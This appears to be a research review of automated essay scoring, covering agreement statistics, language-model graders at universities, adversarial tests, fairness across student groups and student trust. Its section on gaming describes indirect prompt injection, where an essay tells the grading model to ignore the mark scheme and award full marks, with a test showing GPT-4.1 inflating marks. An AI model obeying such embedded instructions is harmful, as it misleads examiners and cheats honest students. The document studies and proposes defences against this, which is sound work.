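The chance total is what we would get, on average, if the grader's marks were shuffled and assigned to the abstracts at random. The grader gave half the abstracts a 4, so of the 39 abstracts that markers had given a 2, an average of 19.5 would get a 4 by chance. The real table has 16. The same calculation for every cell gives a chance total of 400, so QWK is 1 − 296/400, or 0.26. If the grader gives every abstract a 3, shuffling the marks changes nothing, so the observed and chance totals are equal and QWK is 0.

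| Measure | Neural grader | A 3 for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 31% | 33% |
| Agreement within one mark | 79% | 84% |
| Mean error | 0.92 marks | 0.85 marks |
| QWK | 0.26 | 0 |

The grader had therefore learned a little about the quality of the abstracts. But Morris and Morris had not fully tuned it for scoring. They used the marks only as a check before moving on to feedback, and they recommended against awarding machine marks.

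Even so, the table is hard to reconcile with the paper's main accuracy figure, an r² of 0.51. This statistic is meant to measure how much of the variation in human marks the machine's marks account for. Squaring the correlation in the table gives only 0.07. The usual formula for the coefficient of determination, which also penalises marks that are too high or too low overall, gives −0.30. That is worse than giving every abstract the markers' average.

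The 0.51 covers the whole 10-mark exercise, while the table covers only the abstracts. Morris and Morris calculated the 0.51 on the 20 per cent of submissions they had kept back from training, and averaged it over five runs. The table covers nearly all the abstracts, so it probably includes many that the grader had trained on, which should have improved the result. Much of the 0.51 may well come from the four marks given for facts, such as a journal's impact factor, which simple rules can check.

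One weakness of QWK is that it depends on how widely the marks are spread. Gaggioli, Casaburi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment*, tested five language models on 67 essays from an Italian master's course in psychology. QWK was low for all five and not statistically significant. But the markers' totals averaged 26.3 out of 30 and most were close to that, so small errors were enough to change the order of the essays. The same low QWK would be stronger evidence against a machine in a class with a wide range of marks.

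### How disagreement between markers limits a machine

No machine can reach a QWK of 1 against human marks, because the marks themselves contain error. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, worked out how high a score is possible. The derivation starts from a standard assumption in testing theory:

mark = true score + error

An essay's true score is the average mark it would get from the whole pool of markers, and the error is the difference between one marker's mark and that score. The reliability of a single mark, ρ₁, is the share of the variation in marks that comes from differences in true scores. Many research datasets instead use the average of two markers' marks. If the two markers' errors are independent, averaging halves the error variance, so the reliability of the average, ρ₂, is higher.

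Suppose the true scores have a variance of 3 and each marker's errors have a variance of 1:

ρ₁ = 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75

ρ₂ = 3 / (3 + 0.5) = 0.86

Uto shows that a scorer that always gave the true score would have a correlation of √ρ₂, here 0.93, with the two markers' average. A machine whose errors were as large as one marker's would reach √(ρ₁ × ρ₂), or 0.80. The correlation between the two markers would be only ρ₁, or 0.75. QWK is about the same as the correlation when both sets of marks have the same average and spread, and lower otherwise.

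The usual test of near-human accuracy is too easy. It compares the machine's marks with an average of markers' marks, in which individual errors partly cancel out, but it compares each marker with only one other marker, who also makes errors. A machine that matches the 0.75 agreement between two markers therefore has larger errors than a marker does.

Uto applied the method to the essays from the 2012 Automated Student Assessment Prize (ASAP) and to ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by English learners. The figures below are average QWKs. BERT is an early language model that Uto trained on the marked essays, and the last row shows the best published systems that Uto compared with the method.

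| | ASAP | ELLIPSE |
|---|---|---|
| Two markers with each other | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| A machine with one marker's level of error | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| A perfect scorer | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| BERT | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Stronger trained system | 0.82 | 0.69 |

On ELLIPSE, BERT agreed with the markers' average better than the markers agreed with each other, and a company could advertise that as better than human. By Uto's measure, however, BERT was still less accurate than a single marker. The stronger systems passed that test on both collections, but their experiments used slightly different setups, so the comparison is not exact.

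Uto's limits depend on markers making independent errors. If most markers share a bias, averaging two of them will not remove it, and Uto notes that the real ceiling may then be lower. The true score is the average score markers would give, so a machine could reach the ceiling by reproducing their shared mistakes.

### Trained and untrained scorers on the same essays

The best results in this field come from scorers trained on marked answers to the same questions they will later score. In *Beyond Score Prediction* (July 2026), for example, Jin, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small language model, on the ASAP essays. The model reached a QWK of 0.80 on essays it had not seen.

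General-purpose models do much worse on this material without training on it. In *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* (March 2026), Mathew, Taher and colleagues gave six models from the GPT and Llama families the question, the mark scheme and the essay. The newest models were GPT-5 mini and Llama 4 Scout. The researchers used 3,352 essays from two ASAP tasks and 1,917 by undergraduates learning English. On the ASAP tasks, two human markers agreed with each other at a QWK of 0.72, but no model got above 0.30 with either marker. On the undergraduates' essays, the best result was 0.34.

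One of the two ASAP tasks asked 13- and 14-year-olds for an argument, and Uto had also tested BERT on it. BERT, which dates from 2018, reached 0.80 after training, while Llama 3, the best of Mathew and colleagues' untrained models, reached 0.30. Both models scored the same essays, so length and difficulty cannot explain the gap. Unlike Llama 3, BERT had been trained on more than a thousand examples of how these markers used this scale.

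Llama 3 ranked the essays better than its QWK suggests. Its marks correlated at 0.57 with the markers', and correlation ignores differences in the overall level and spread of the marks. Llama 3 lost roughly half of the possible agreement because it used the scale differently. Mathew and colleagues found that all the models tended to avoid extreme marks, giving weak essays higher marks than the markers had and strong essays lower ones. Showing a model two marked examples sometimes helped a little.

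Untrained models can be consistently too generous or too harsh. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) used 764 essays from Estonia's school-leaving exam. Human marks averaged 13.95 out of 27, while a GPT-based scorer that the researchers labelled "harsh" averaged 18.2.

### Three universities, three models

Universities would mostly be using untrained models, and the largest test of these on degree work is OpRaise, a Cambridge-led project. It collected 761 psychology assignments that 125 students submitted for their degrees between 2022 and 2025 at Cambridge, Nottingham and Manchester Metropolitan. In March 2026 the researchers had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark every assignment out of 100, without showing them any marked examples. They used Gemini 3 Flash because Google's larger models could not handle so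 many requests reliably.

The researchers tried 27 versions of the instructions on 153 of the assignments and kept the best version for each model. The project's first report, OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, which came out in May, then gave results for all 761, including the 153 used to choose the instructions. That can flatter a system, much as it flatters a student to sit an exam containing questions from the revision class. The full paper corrected this in October. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, reported results only for the other 608, and they were almost the same. These are the figures for a weighted average of the three models' marks:

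| | Cambridge | Nottingham | Manchester Metropolitan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignments tested | 106 | 138 | 364 |
| Same degree band | 63% | 53% | 35% |
| Mean error (out of 100) | 5.2 | 5.2 | 8.3 |
| QWK | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Rank correlation | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.39 |

The bands are the British degree classes: a first for 70 and above, an upper second for the 60s, a lower second for the 50s, a third for the 40s and a fail below that. The staff and students the project consulted thought a match on the band was more meaningful than a correlation. But matching the band is open to the same objection as agreement within one mark. At Manchester Metropolitan, 36 per cent of the assignments had human marks in the 60s, so giving everyone an upper second would have matched the band slightly more often than three frontier models did. At Cambridge, it would have matched 53 per cent of the time, compared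 with 63 per cent for the models. The models did rank the work better than chance at all three universities, which giving everyone the same band could not do.

Corsi and colleagues had only one moderated mark for each assignment, so they took their human benchmark from older studies. In British psychology degrees, first and second markers' marks correlated at between 0.47 and 0.93 on compulsory units. The models' result is inside that range at Cambridge, at the very bottom of it at Nottingham, and below it at Manchester Metropolitan. Even if marks at Manchester Metropolitan were as unreliable as those on the worst of these units, Uto's reasoning implies that a perfect scorer could reach √0.47, or about 0.69. Noisy human marking alone is therefore unlikely to explain the models' result of 0.39 there.

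### Marks pulled to the middle

The models' most serious fault was bunching their marks together. When human marks for two assignments were ten marks apart, the models' average marks were only 2.7 apart. They overmarked work with human marks below 50 by an average of 11.6 marks and undermarked first-class work by 11.9. Their marks for assignments in the low 60s were about right.

Some of this shrinkage would happen even with a perfect scorer. An essay with a mark of 75 is more likely than most to have had a generous marker, so its true score is probably a little lower. On Uto's assumptions, if single marks had a reliability of 0.7, a perfect scorer would shrink a ten-mark gap to seven marks on average. But a gap of 2.7 marks is far smaller than marker error could explain, even at a reliability of 0.47.

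The researchers told the models that language models tend to compress marks and instructed them to counter this. The instruction did not improve accuracy for any of them and made Claude's worse. Giving them the full mark scheme raised Gemini's mean error by 1.26 marks and made almost no difference to the other two.

Corsi and colleagues also tried to correct the marks afterwards. Claude was too harsh overall, and adding 3.9 to every mark cut its mean error from 7.4 to 6.7 and raised its QWK from 0.39 to 0.46. Then stretching the marks to match the spread of the human ones raised QWK to 0.49, but it also raised the mean error to 7.6, because stretching magnifies the mistakes along with the real differences. A vendor could therefore truthfully report the higher QWK even though the marks were less accurate on average.

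The models were very consistent. When the researchers had each model mark 165 assignments five times, the degree band stayed the same for 87 to 99 per cent of assignments, depending on the model. This reduces the worry that a student's mark might depend on the luck of one run, but it also means that marking an essay again with the same model will not reveal an error. Using a second model helps little, because all three were wrong in the same direction on 63 per cent of assignments, compared with the 19 per cent Corsi and colleagues would have expected if the errors were independent. The models agreed with each other most at Manchester Metropolitan, where they agreed least with the human markers.

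Nobody has explained why the results varied so much between universities. In May, the University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* suggested that the range of grades was responsible, since it was narrowest at Cambridge and models do best on middling work. Corsi and colleagues tested this in October and found that the mix of grades accounted for only about 12 per cent of the difference in mean error between Manchester Metropolitan and Cambridge. Even for work in the 60s, the mean error was 5.4 marks at Manchester Metropolitan and 2.4 at Cambridge. The assignments, the students' writing or the human marking might explain the rest. Until the cause is known, a university can't safely rely on another university's accuracy figures.

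### Fifty bioscience essays

A smaller study found the same bunching in a different subject. In *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* (August 2026), Kay, Rutherford and colleagues had GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant mark 50 first-year bioscience essays of about 1,500 words from a British university. The models marked the essays on seven criteria, and the researchers combined those marks into an overall mark.

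The model marked essays under four arrangements. In the first, it got the mark scheme and an essay. In the second, it marked the essays one after another in the same chat. In the third, it also got human marks to learn from, and in the fourth, it got those marks with the markers' comments.

The models' average overall marks looked plausible, ranging from 3.6 marks below the human average of 66.1 to 7.3 above it. But their overall marks for individual essays ranged from 24 too low to 21 too high. Kay and colleagues estimated that an essay with a human mark of 50 would get about 16 marks too many, and one with 80 about 13 too few. Across all the criteria and arrangements, the machine's mark rose by only 0.038 for each extra human mark. A student who used ChatGPT to check a draft would learn almost nothing from its mark about whether the essay was weak or excellent.

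That slope probably makes the models look somewhat worse than they were. Only one person marked each essay, and one person's mark on a single criterion is noisy. The researchers had also picked essays to cover a wide range of marks, so very weak and very strong work, where the models do worst, was more common than in an ordinary class.

Cardiff University's press release *GenAI cannot accurately mark essays in Higher Education* (2026) quotes Kay as saying that the models fell short "even with extensive training". That training consisted of marks and comments supplied in a chat. Nobody adjusted the models' weights using hundreds of marked essays, as Uto did with BERT, so the study doesn't show how well a scorer trained that way would do on the same task.

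### Why the results differ so much

Training explains a large part of the gap between the best ASAP results and the university studies. A mark scheme may say that a good essay is "well developed", but only marked examples can show how much development a particular group of markers expects for a 4. One sign of this is how closely marks follow essay length. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (November 2026), which tested newer models without marked examples, found a correlation with length of 0.73 for human marks and typically 0.42 for the models' marks. The models agreed best with markers on questions where human marks depended least on length. A scorer trained on marked essays would learn to follow length as the markers do, whether or not that is good marking.

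Training also needs many answers to the same question. The ASAP collection has 723 to 1,805 essays for each of its eight questions, while the OpRaise assignments covered 87 tasks, with an average of fewer than nine essays each. The ASAP essays are also much shorter than most degree essays, averaging 150 to 350 words on all but one of the questions.

In March, *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) tested the effect of adding a few marked essays to the instructions when models marked short physics essays. The examples reduced the mean error by bringing the models' marks closer to the human average, but the models still ranked the essays no better than chance. The paper also warns that the human marks for this task may not have supported a stable ranking, in which case no scorer could have done well.

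The strongest evidence for untrained models comes from tasks with much more detailed criteria. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026) used 631 German responses from assessments in economics and medicine, each marked by two to five people. They split the marking into 103 criteria and measured how agreement among the markers changed when a model replaced one of them. With the best combination of model and instructions, agreement stayed the same or improved on 91 criteria. They chose from 15 models and 523 sets of instructions, and the best of so many options tends to look better than it would on fresh responses. Still, the result suggests that general models may do better when they answer many narrow questions about a text than when they place a whole essay on a 100-point scale.

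Poor accuracy is enough reason for universities to hold back, whatever students think about opacity. The scorers with near-human results need more marked essays than most departments will ever have, and the general models that departments could use immediately have not reached that accuracy on university work. This argument is weaker for a large exam board, which has thousands of answers to every question, although an English board would start each session with none of them marked.

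### Whether newer models do better

ChatGPT had already reached version 5.5 by the time Kay and colleagues submitted their paper, and neither they nor OpRaise tested anything as recent as GPT-6 Astra. Models have improved so quickly at other tasks that nobody should treat the spring 2026 figures as a permanent limit.

A more capable model may not fix the problem by itself. Mathew and colleagues found no steady improvement from one generation of models to the next. On the ASAP argument task, Llama 4 Scout had a QWK of 0.15, while the much older Llama 2 had 0.28. In the bioscience study, GPT-5.1 Instant was not clearly better than GPT-4o either. However much biology a model is trained on, it can learn what a department means by a mark of 68 only from that department's own marks.

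The most recent results, from November in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, are more encouraging about ranking than about the marks themselves. Depending on the model, 5 to 18 per cent of essays got a score at least two points away from the human one. For GLM-5.2 the figure was 6 per cent, which would be 60 students in a year group of 1,000. In some cases the human score may have been the wrong one, but a marker would have to reread those essays to find out.

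## What neural graders reward, and how they can be misled or unfair

A scorer that relies on stand-ins for quality, such as length, can agree closely with human markers when students are writing for human readers. Once students know that a machine is marking, they have a reason to pad their essays. If they did, the scorer would agree less closely with human markers, even though the scorer itself had not changed.

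A board can look for such weaknesses by altering essays and scoring them again, as researchers do to check a model's stated reasons. This works even on an opaque network, but it only finds weaknesses that somebody has thought to test for.

### Scrambled and false essays

The best-known tests of neural graders date from 2020 and 2021, and the scorers they tested are now outdated. In *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems*, Kabra, Bhatia and colleagues (2020) tested four neural graders and one feature-based engine on the ASAP essays. They inserted song lyrics, political speeches, false statements and unrelated lines from Wikipedia, changing the length of an essay by up to a quarter. On a ten-point scale, the scorers took off two points at most and in some tests added about one, while human raters took off three or four. Although any marker would notice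 song lyrics, these raters were probably harsher than a marker coming to the essay fresh, because they knew what mark the original had received.

In *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat!*, Parekh, Singla and colleagues (2020) used integrated gradients to rank the words in each essay by their influence on the mark, then rebuilt essays from the most influential words alone. The results were ungrammatical strings of words that no marker would have accepted as essays. For SkipFlow, a scorer designed to take coherence into account, about 31 per cent of the words were enough to reproduce the original mark to within a point. A second scorer needed about 51 per cent.

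One point is a third of the scale on some ASAP questions and a thirtieth on another, so the 31 per cent is more impressive for some questions than for others. Students without access to the network also could not have picked out the words themselves. Even so, SkipFlow was plainly not tracking the argument as it was supposed to.

A follow-up paper, *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (Singla, Parekh and colleagues, 2021), also tested a scorer based on BERT. An "overstable" scorer barely reacts to large changes in an essay. Shuffling an essay's sentences changed BERT's marks by about 3 per cent and SkipFlow's by about 10 per cent, and roughly half of the changed marks went up. Two experienced raters who compared the original and shuffled essays agreed that the marks should have gone down.

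The same scorers were also oversensitive to tiny changes, which could move the mark a long way. On one question, adding the words "loyalty gratitude friendship" raised SkipFlow's mark for every essay, by an average of half the scale. Singla and colleagues traced this to chance patterns in the training data. "Homesickness", for example, was unusually common in essays with the top mark for one question, so the scorer had learned to treat the word itself as a sign of quality. Each question had fewer than 2,000 essays, so such coincidences could easily occur.

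### The same tests on language models

Newer trained scorers can have the same weakness as older ones. Ravindran and Choi found in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM-based AES* (2025) that a scorer based on DeBERTa was highly susceptible to simple duplication of the text. Walsh and Ivan report in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (2026) that duplication raised its scores by an average of 0.93 on a scale from 1 to 6. They ran the same test and several others on a scorer that uses GPT-5 models.

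Walsh and Ivan's scorer marks short answers about how a student would handle a situation, such as a quarrel between the leaders of a group project. Its language model identifies relevant behaviour in the answer, and a regression formula converts the results into a mark from 1 to 5. Walsh and Ivan altered 545 answers, averaging 54 words each.

| Change to the answers | Average mark |
|---|---|
| None | 3.11 |
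| Whole answer repeated | 2.82 |
| Sentence added to name the skill being tested | 3.09 |
| Scenario restated at the end | 3.12 |
| Stock sentence added about being respectful | 3.28 |
| Random errors in 30% of characters | 2.98 |
| Rewritten in very simple English | 2.89 |
| Rewritten in more complex English | 3.22 |
| Matched with another question on the same skill | 2.38 |
| Matched with a question on a different skill | 1.69 |

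Repeating the answer lowered the mark, and restating the question barely changed it despite adding 77 per cent to the length. Older scorers did much worse on both. Scoring was less reliable with the stock sentence and with answers to the wrong question. The stock sentence raised the average mark and narrowed the spread, which suggests that weaker answers gained the most. When answers were paired with a different question on the same skill, only 13 per cent got the minimum mark, so a student who had memorised one good answer about teamwork could score higher with it than with a poor answer to the actual question.

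Applying these results to essay exams would be rash. The answers were very short, the test was low-stakes, and Walsh and Ivan work for the company that runs it. Their scorer was also designed to ignore the quality of the writing. They rightly count its tolerance of spelling errors as a success, but it would be a serious fault in a language exam.

*Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026), a second test of a language model, found that paraphrasing students' answers hardly affected the model's reliability. Typing errors and the kind of mistakes software makes when transcribing a page did reduce it, which is a concern for England's handwritten scripts. Swapping words for synonyms reduced it most, but some swaps changed the meaning or broke the grammar, so the model may have been right to mark those answers down.

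### Writing for the machine

Students who want high marks from an automated scorer are usually advised to write at length and use impressive words. Padding did work on many older scorers, but the evidence on vocabulary is less clear. Critics of automated scoring have shown that some engines gave high marks to computer-generated nonsense full of obscure words. But Parekh and colleagues found that words such as "legerdemain" and "propinquity" counted against an essay in the scorers they studied. Singla and colleagues, however, found many archaic words among those most effective at changing marks. Which rare words helped seems to have depended on quirks of the training essays, so a student without access to the scorer would mostly have been guessing.

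Students might get higher marks from a language model if they write like one. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* reports a test in which GPT-4.1 wrote 20 essays for Estonia's school-leaving exam and then marked them, using the same "harsh" instructions that had given real students an average of 18.2. It gave 19 of the essays full marks and the other one 26 out of 27. GPT-4.1 was given a version of the mark scheme before it wrote, and human markers did not mark the essays, so the essays may have been very good, or GPT-4.1 may favour prose like its own.

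The newest way to cheat is to include instructions to the model in the essay, such as a sentence telling it to ignore the mark scheme and award full marks. This technique, called indirect prompt injection, works because a prompted language model receives the mark scheme and the essay as one stretch of text and can't reliably separate instructions from material to be marked. A simple trained network that only outputs a number isn't exposed to it, because it doesn't follow instructions.

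In June 2025, Morley and Walland knew of no test of prompt injection on an automated marker. The Estonian researchers have since run a small one. They added an instruction of this kind to 100 essays by 15- and 16-year-olds and had GPT-4.1 mark them. The marks rose by an average of 6.43 out of 27. Every essay gained at least 2 marks, and one gained 16. The experiment covers one older model with no protection in place, so it doesn't show how often the trick would work on a well-defended system, but it does show what a board would risk by pasting essays into a chatbot along with the mark scheme.

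### Defences against gaming

The simplest protection is to tell the model that everything between certain markers is the student's work and that it must not obey any instructions there. Morley and Walland recommend several layers of defence, because no single one is perfect. Before an exam, a board can pay people to attack its own scorer. During marking, a separate model can screen essays for suspicious text before they reach the scorer. Human readers are a strong defence against hidden instructions, since an instruction to award full marks looks absurd to a person, but they protect only the essays they read.

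Testing companies have long used software to flag unusual responses. ETS attaches advisory flags to essays that e-rater may not score properly. Walsh and Ivan recommend flags even for scorers that do well in tests with altered essays, partly because their own scorer did not give every off-topic answer the lowest mark.

Singla and colleagues built a detector that used a language model to measure how improbable each essay's wording was. For one question, it caught all the shuffled essays, all the computer-generated nonsense and 82.5 per cent of the essays with swapped synonyms. It also wrongly flagged 0.9 per cent of normal essays. In an exam with 100,000 honest entrants, it would wrongly flag 900. If another 100 students had cheated and the detector caught them all, nine out of ten flagged essays would still be honest work. Boards should therefore send flagged essays to a marker and never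 treat a flag as proof of cheating. They would also need to check whether such a detector flagged language learners, whose phrasing may be less predictable, more often than other students.

A trick that fools the scorer is harder to detect when only a few students know it. Morley and Walland worry that a phrase that works could spread through online forums to thousands of students, but experienced markers would notice a phrase used that widely, and software could search every script for it in minutes.

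### How unfairness gets in

A scorer can also treat groups of students differently even when no one tries to mislead it. If markers were harsher on one group's style of writing, a network trained on their marks will probably be harsher too. A language model also picks up associations from the text it was first trained on. Morley and Walland note that it learns to predict the next word, and that a stereotype such as linking "he" with doctors can make its predictions more accurate. Later training on people's preferences may add the biases of the people consulted.

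Exam boards already remove names from scripts, but this deals with only part of the problem. Morley and Walland describe a 2024 experiment by Hofmann and colleagues, who gave language models matching passages in standard American English and African American English and asked for adjectives to describe the writer. GPT-4 chose positive adjectives when the researchers stated that the writer was African American, but adjectives that matched negative stereotypes when dialect was the only clue. The experiment did not involve marking essays, so it is a reason to test scorers for the same effect, not evidence that they have it.

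### Measuring the difference between groups

A difference in average marks does not prove bias, because one group may have written better essays. Researchers therefore usually compare the machine's mark, S, with the human mark, H, for the same essay. Plasencia-Calaña explains the standard measures. The first calculates how much of the variation in the squared error, (S − H)², is accounted for by the students' group, which shows whether the machine is less accurate for some groups. The second uses the plain difference, S − H, to show whether the machine gives one group higher marks relative to the human marks. The third compares the machine's marks between groups for essays with the same human mark. If essays that markers gave a 4 received an average machine mark of 4.2 in one group and 3.9 in another, the gap would be 0.3.

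*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) is the largest recent comparison of this kind. Gayed used a version of Google's Gemma 3 trained on 480 marked essays to score 12,100 TOEFL essays, 1,100 from speakers of each of 11 languages. The human marks were available only as low, medium or high bands. Within every band, the model scored speakers of European languages 0.21 to 0.33 points higher on a five-point scale than speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean.

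The offset in the table shows, in standard deviations, how far a group's scores were above or below the average for essays that human graders placed in the same band. The last column gives the share of each group's high-band essays that the model placed in the medium band.

| First language | Essays in the high band | Offset | High-band essays marked down |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 61% | +0.55 | 14% |
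| Hindi | 58% | +0.29 | 20% |
| French | 42% | +0.32 | 21% |
| Spanish | 42% | +0.11 | 25% |
| Turkish | 36% | −0.01 | 26% |
| Telugu | 32% | −0.10 | 31% |
| Italian | 28% | −0.01 | 29% |
| Chinese | 25% | −0.23 | 43% |
| Korean | 23% | −0.34 | 42% |
| Arabic | 18% | −0.24 | 41% |
| Japanese | 17% | −0.34 | 48% |

A Japanese speaker's high-band essay was more than three times as likely to be marked down as a German speaker's. Gayed ruled out one explanation, that the model was trained on too few essays from some groups. It was trained on about as many essays by Korean speakers as by Spanish speakers, yet the two groups' scores were offset in opposite directions.

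Gayed leaves open whether the pattern is bias or a real difference in quality that three broad bands hide. The table somewhat supports the second explanation. Ranking the groups by offset gives almost the same order as ranking them by their share of high-band essays, with a rank correlation of about 0.96. A fair scorer would be expected to produce this pattern, because the high band runs from 4 to 5, and a group with many strong writers will probably have more essays near the top of it. This explanation also fits the results for Hindi speakers better than a divide between Europe and East Asia does. But the pattern doesn't rule out bias, since a scorer that exaggerated a preference the markers already had would produce it too. The markers' original half-point scores could help settle the question, but they are not public.

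### Other findings by language, gender and ethnicity

Other studies also find more problems with language background than with gender. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) asked a model to mark each essay and guess the student's background. When the model correctly guessed students' first-language background, its marking errors were larger for non-native writers than for native ones. The correct guesses may not have caused the errors, because essays recognisably written by learners may simply be harder to mark. Differences by gender were minimal, and significant on only one set of essays.

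Huang and Wilson (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring*, compared language models with a traditional engine on essays by students learning English. The traditional engine's scores differed more from human markers' scores overall, while the language models' differences were subtler. An older engine that is easier to interpret is therefore not necessarily fairer.

Some scorers pass these checks. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) found no bias by gender, task or language of use in its main analysis of a French language certification test. Small biases by language and task appeared in only one of the ten models trained, and only among essays on which the human markers had agreed weakly. None appeared on a separate collection of essays.

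There is much less evidence on ethnicity. Morley and Walland point out that researchers have done little to test whether automated markers respond to the language of particular ethnic groups. Results on students' first language can't fill this gap, because many students from ethnic minorities are native speakers.

### What a fair comparison with markers would be

Defenders of automated scoring can fairly reply that human markers are inconsistent too. Two markers assess every Estonian upper secondary exam essay, and a third reads it if they differ by more than 30 per cent. *Machine-Assisted Grading* reports that 8.5 per cent of the 7,672 essays needed a third marker in 2024. Of the 96 students who appealed that year, 60 per cent had their marks raised. Two trained markers had missed these errors, though the typical mark is probably much sounder than that figure implies, because students appeal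 when they think they have a good case.

Human markers can also respond to things they are supposed to ignore. Walsh and Ivan cite earlier research in which human raters gave very different marks to texts with and without spelling errors. Such errors barely affected Walsh and Ivan's own scorer. The British experiments that Morley and Walland cite suggest otherwise about human markers. In one, Baird varied the names and handwriting on A-level chemistry and English scripts to suggest male or female students, and it made no difference to the marks.

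Comparing a machine's marks with human marks cannot show which are fairer, because the comparison treats the human marks as correct. If markers were biased against a group, a machine that copied them perfectly would appear to have no bias, and a fairer machine would appear to favour that group.

Baird's design avoids this problem. Researchers could prepare two versions of an essay that differ only in something the mark scheme says is irrelevant, such as a phrase typical of one dialect. The scorer would mark both versions, and two separate groups of trained markers would mark one version each, without being told about the test. Researchers wouldn't need to know the essay's correct mark, because they would only be measuring whether, and by how much, the change shifts the scorer's marks and the human markers' marks. Altered-essay tests could work the same way, with markers who haven't seen the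 original or its mark. Running the scorer thousands of times would cost little, so most of the money would go on paying enough markers to detect a small bias.

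## Whether students trust machine marks and machine feedback

Even if a neural grader were as fair and accurate as a human marker, students might not accept its marks. Morris and Morris argue that institutions have been slow to adopt these systems because students distrust machine marks, and that students distrust the marks because nobody can explain them. There is good evidence that students object to a machine marking alone, but much less that explanations would change their minds or that their objections keep the systems out of use.

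### How much students distrust machine marks

Most students who reject marking by a machine alone will accept machine marking if a person is also involved. Braun, Rogetzer and colleagues asked 43 students, most of them studying business, who should mark their next exam (*Students' Perspective on AI-Supported Assessment of Open-Ended Questions in Higher Education*, 2023). 86 per cent chose a person and an AI together, and nearly all the rest chose a person alone. The paper gives support for AI alone as 0.5 per cent, although a single student in a group of 43 would be about 2.3 per cent.

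A larger experiment had a similar result. In *Human Oversight and Acceptance of AI-Assisted Assessment Among University Students*, Daronkola, Sadeghi and colleagues asked 340 students to choose repeatedly between imaginary marking arrangements. These differed in who did the marking, whether it recognised creativity, how reliable it was, how the feedback was put together and how soon it came back. The researchers estimated that who did the marking affected students' choices most. According to the experiment's data page, *AI-assisted marking in higher education*, students consistently preferred a person and an AI together and strongly rejected AI alone. Evidence of reliability also had a large effect, though students judged it only from a description.

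In the Wonkhe article, Jim Dickinson objects that survey questions on AI marking don't specify what sort they mean, whether it would make marks more consistent, or what else a university could do with the money it spends on markers. Students, he writes, "need a conversation, not boxes to tick". The choice experiment supports his first objection, because a question that asked only about "AI marking" would have combined the arrangement students liked best with the one they liked least. But a conversation may not produce agreement. Leiden University's *Students and lecturers come up with 32 rules for fair assessment* (2026) describes an assembly on assessment and generative AI whose members produced the rules but still held diverse views on the technology.

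Students' trust also depends on the kind of work being marked. Braun and colleagues' students would let AI assess closed questions but wanted people to assess any that "leave room for interpretation", which includes nearly every essay. Students were more enthusiastic in *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (Orgill, Rice and colleagues, 2026), in which GPT-4 marked 155 American introductory programming students' short explanations of what pieces of code did. Their average answer to whether they would like GPT-4 to mark their exams was about 0.8 on a scale from −2 (disagree) to 2 (agree).

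That shows little distrust, but the answers were short and either right or wrong, and students on the course could already appeal to staff about machine marks. Orgill and colleagues contrast their results with an earlier study of mathematical proofs, a more complex task. In that study, only about half of the students were satisfied with a language model that marked about as accurately as people did.

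Braun and colleagues expected students who knew how erratic human marking can be to be more open to machines, so they also questioned 38 students who had worked as teaching assistants. These students were more aware of markers' moods, fatigue and gaps in knowledge than the other 43, but they were no more willing to accept AI. An idealised picture of human marking therefore doesn't seem to be why students want a person involved.

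### Whether explanations raise trust

In *The Effects of Explanations in Automated Essay Scoring Systems on Student Trust and Motivation*, Conijn, Kahr and Snijders (2023) tested whether explaining an essay scorer affects students' trust in it. They designed two explanations based on published guidelines and their own study of what students needed to know about such a system. One was a full written account of how the system worked in general, and the other was a statement of its accuracy. Neither affected students' trust or motivation compared with no explanation.

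The grade itself strongly influenced students' trust, especially how far it was from the grade they had estimated for themselves. If the same holds for university essays, language models' tendency to pull marks towards the middle could damage trust as well as accuracy, because students who write first-class essays and expect a first would often get a much lower mark.

This counts against the St Andrews argument but doesn't refute it, because both explanations were about the system as a whole. Neither covered why a student's own essay had received its grade, which is what a disappointed student is most likely to ask.

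Orgill and colleagues ran a similar test on their programming students. They told 81 students that the grader had been checked against real student answers, marked answers on overall meaning instead of keywords and was about as accurate as people. They quizzed these students on the information and, with each question, showed them how accurate the grader had been on past answers. They told the other 74 only that an AI was marking their work. The table gives each group's average answers on the scale from −2 to 2.

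| Statement | Given information | Not given information |
|---|---|---|
| The marking was accurate | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| The comments were helpful | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| I would like this grader's feedback when preparing for exams | 1.07 | 0.95 |
| I would like this grader to mark my exams | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| I would rather wait a week for a person's feedback | −0.02 | −0.05 |

The information made students think the marking was more accurate, but it did not make them more willing to have the grader mark their exams. The difference in perceived accuracy was the only statistically significant one, and it is weak evidence. The researchers compared the groups on nine questions, and chance alone could produce at least one difference that strong in roughly one experiment in five. They had also just told one group that the grader was accurate, so some of those students may have been repeating what they had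 read.

By contrast, *The Effects of SHAP Mechanism Disclosure on Trust in LLM Scoring*, presented at a conference in April 2026, found that disclosing the SHAP mechanism significantly increased people's reported trust in a language model's essay scores. SHAP breaks down individual marks, so it comes closer to explaining a mark than an accuracy statement does. But the Orgill results suggest that thinking better of a grader does not always make students willing to let it decide an exam result. An institution could also use SHAP's figures to win more trust in the scorer than is justified.

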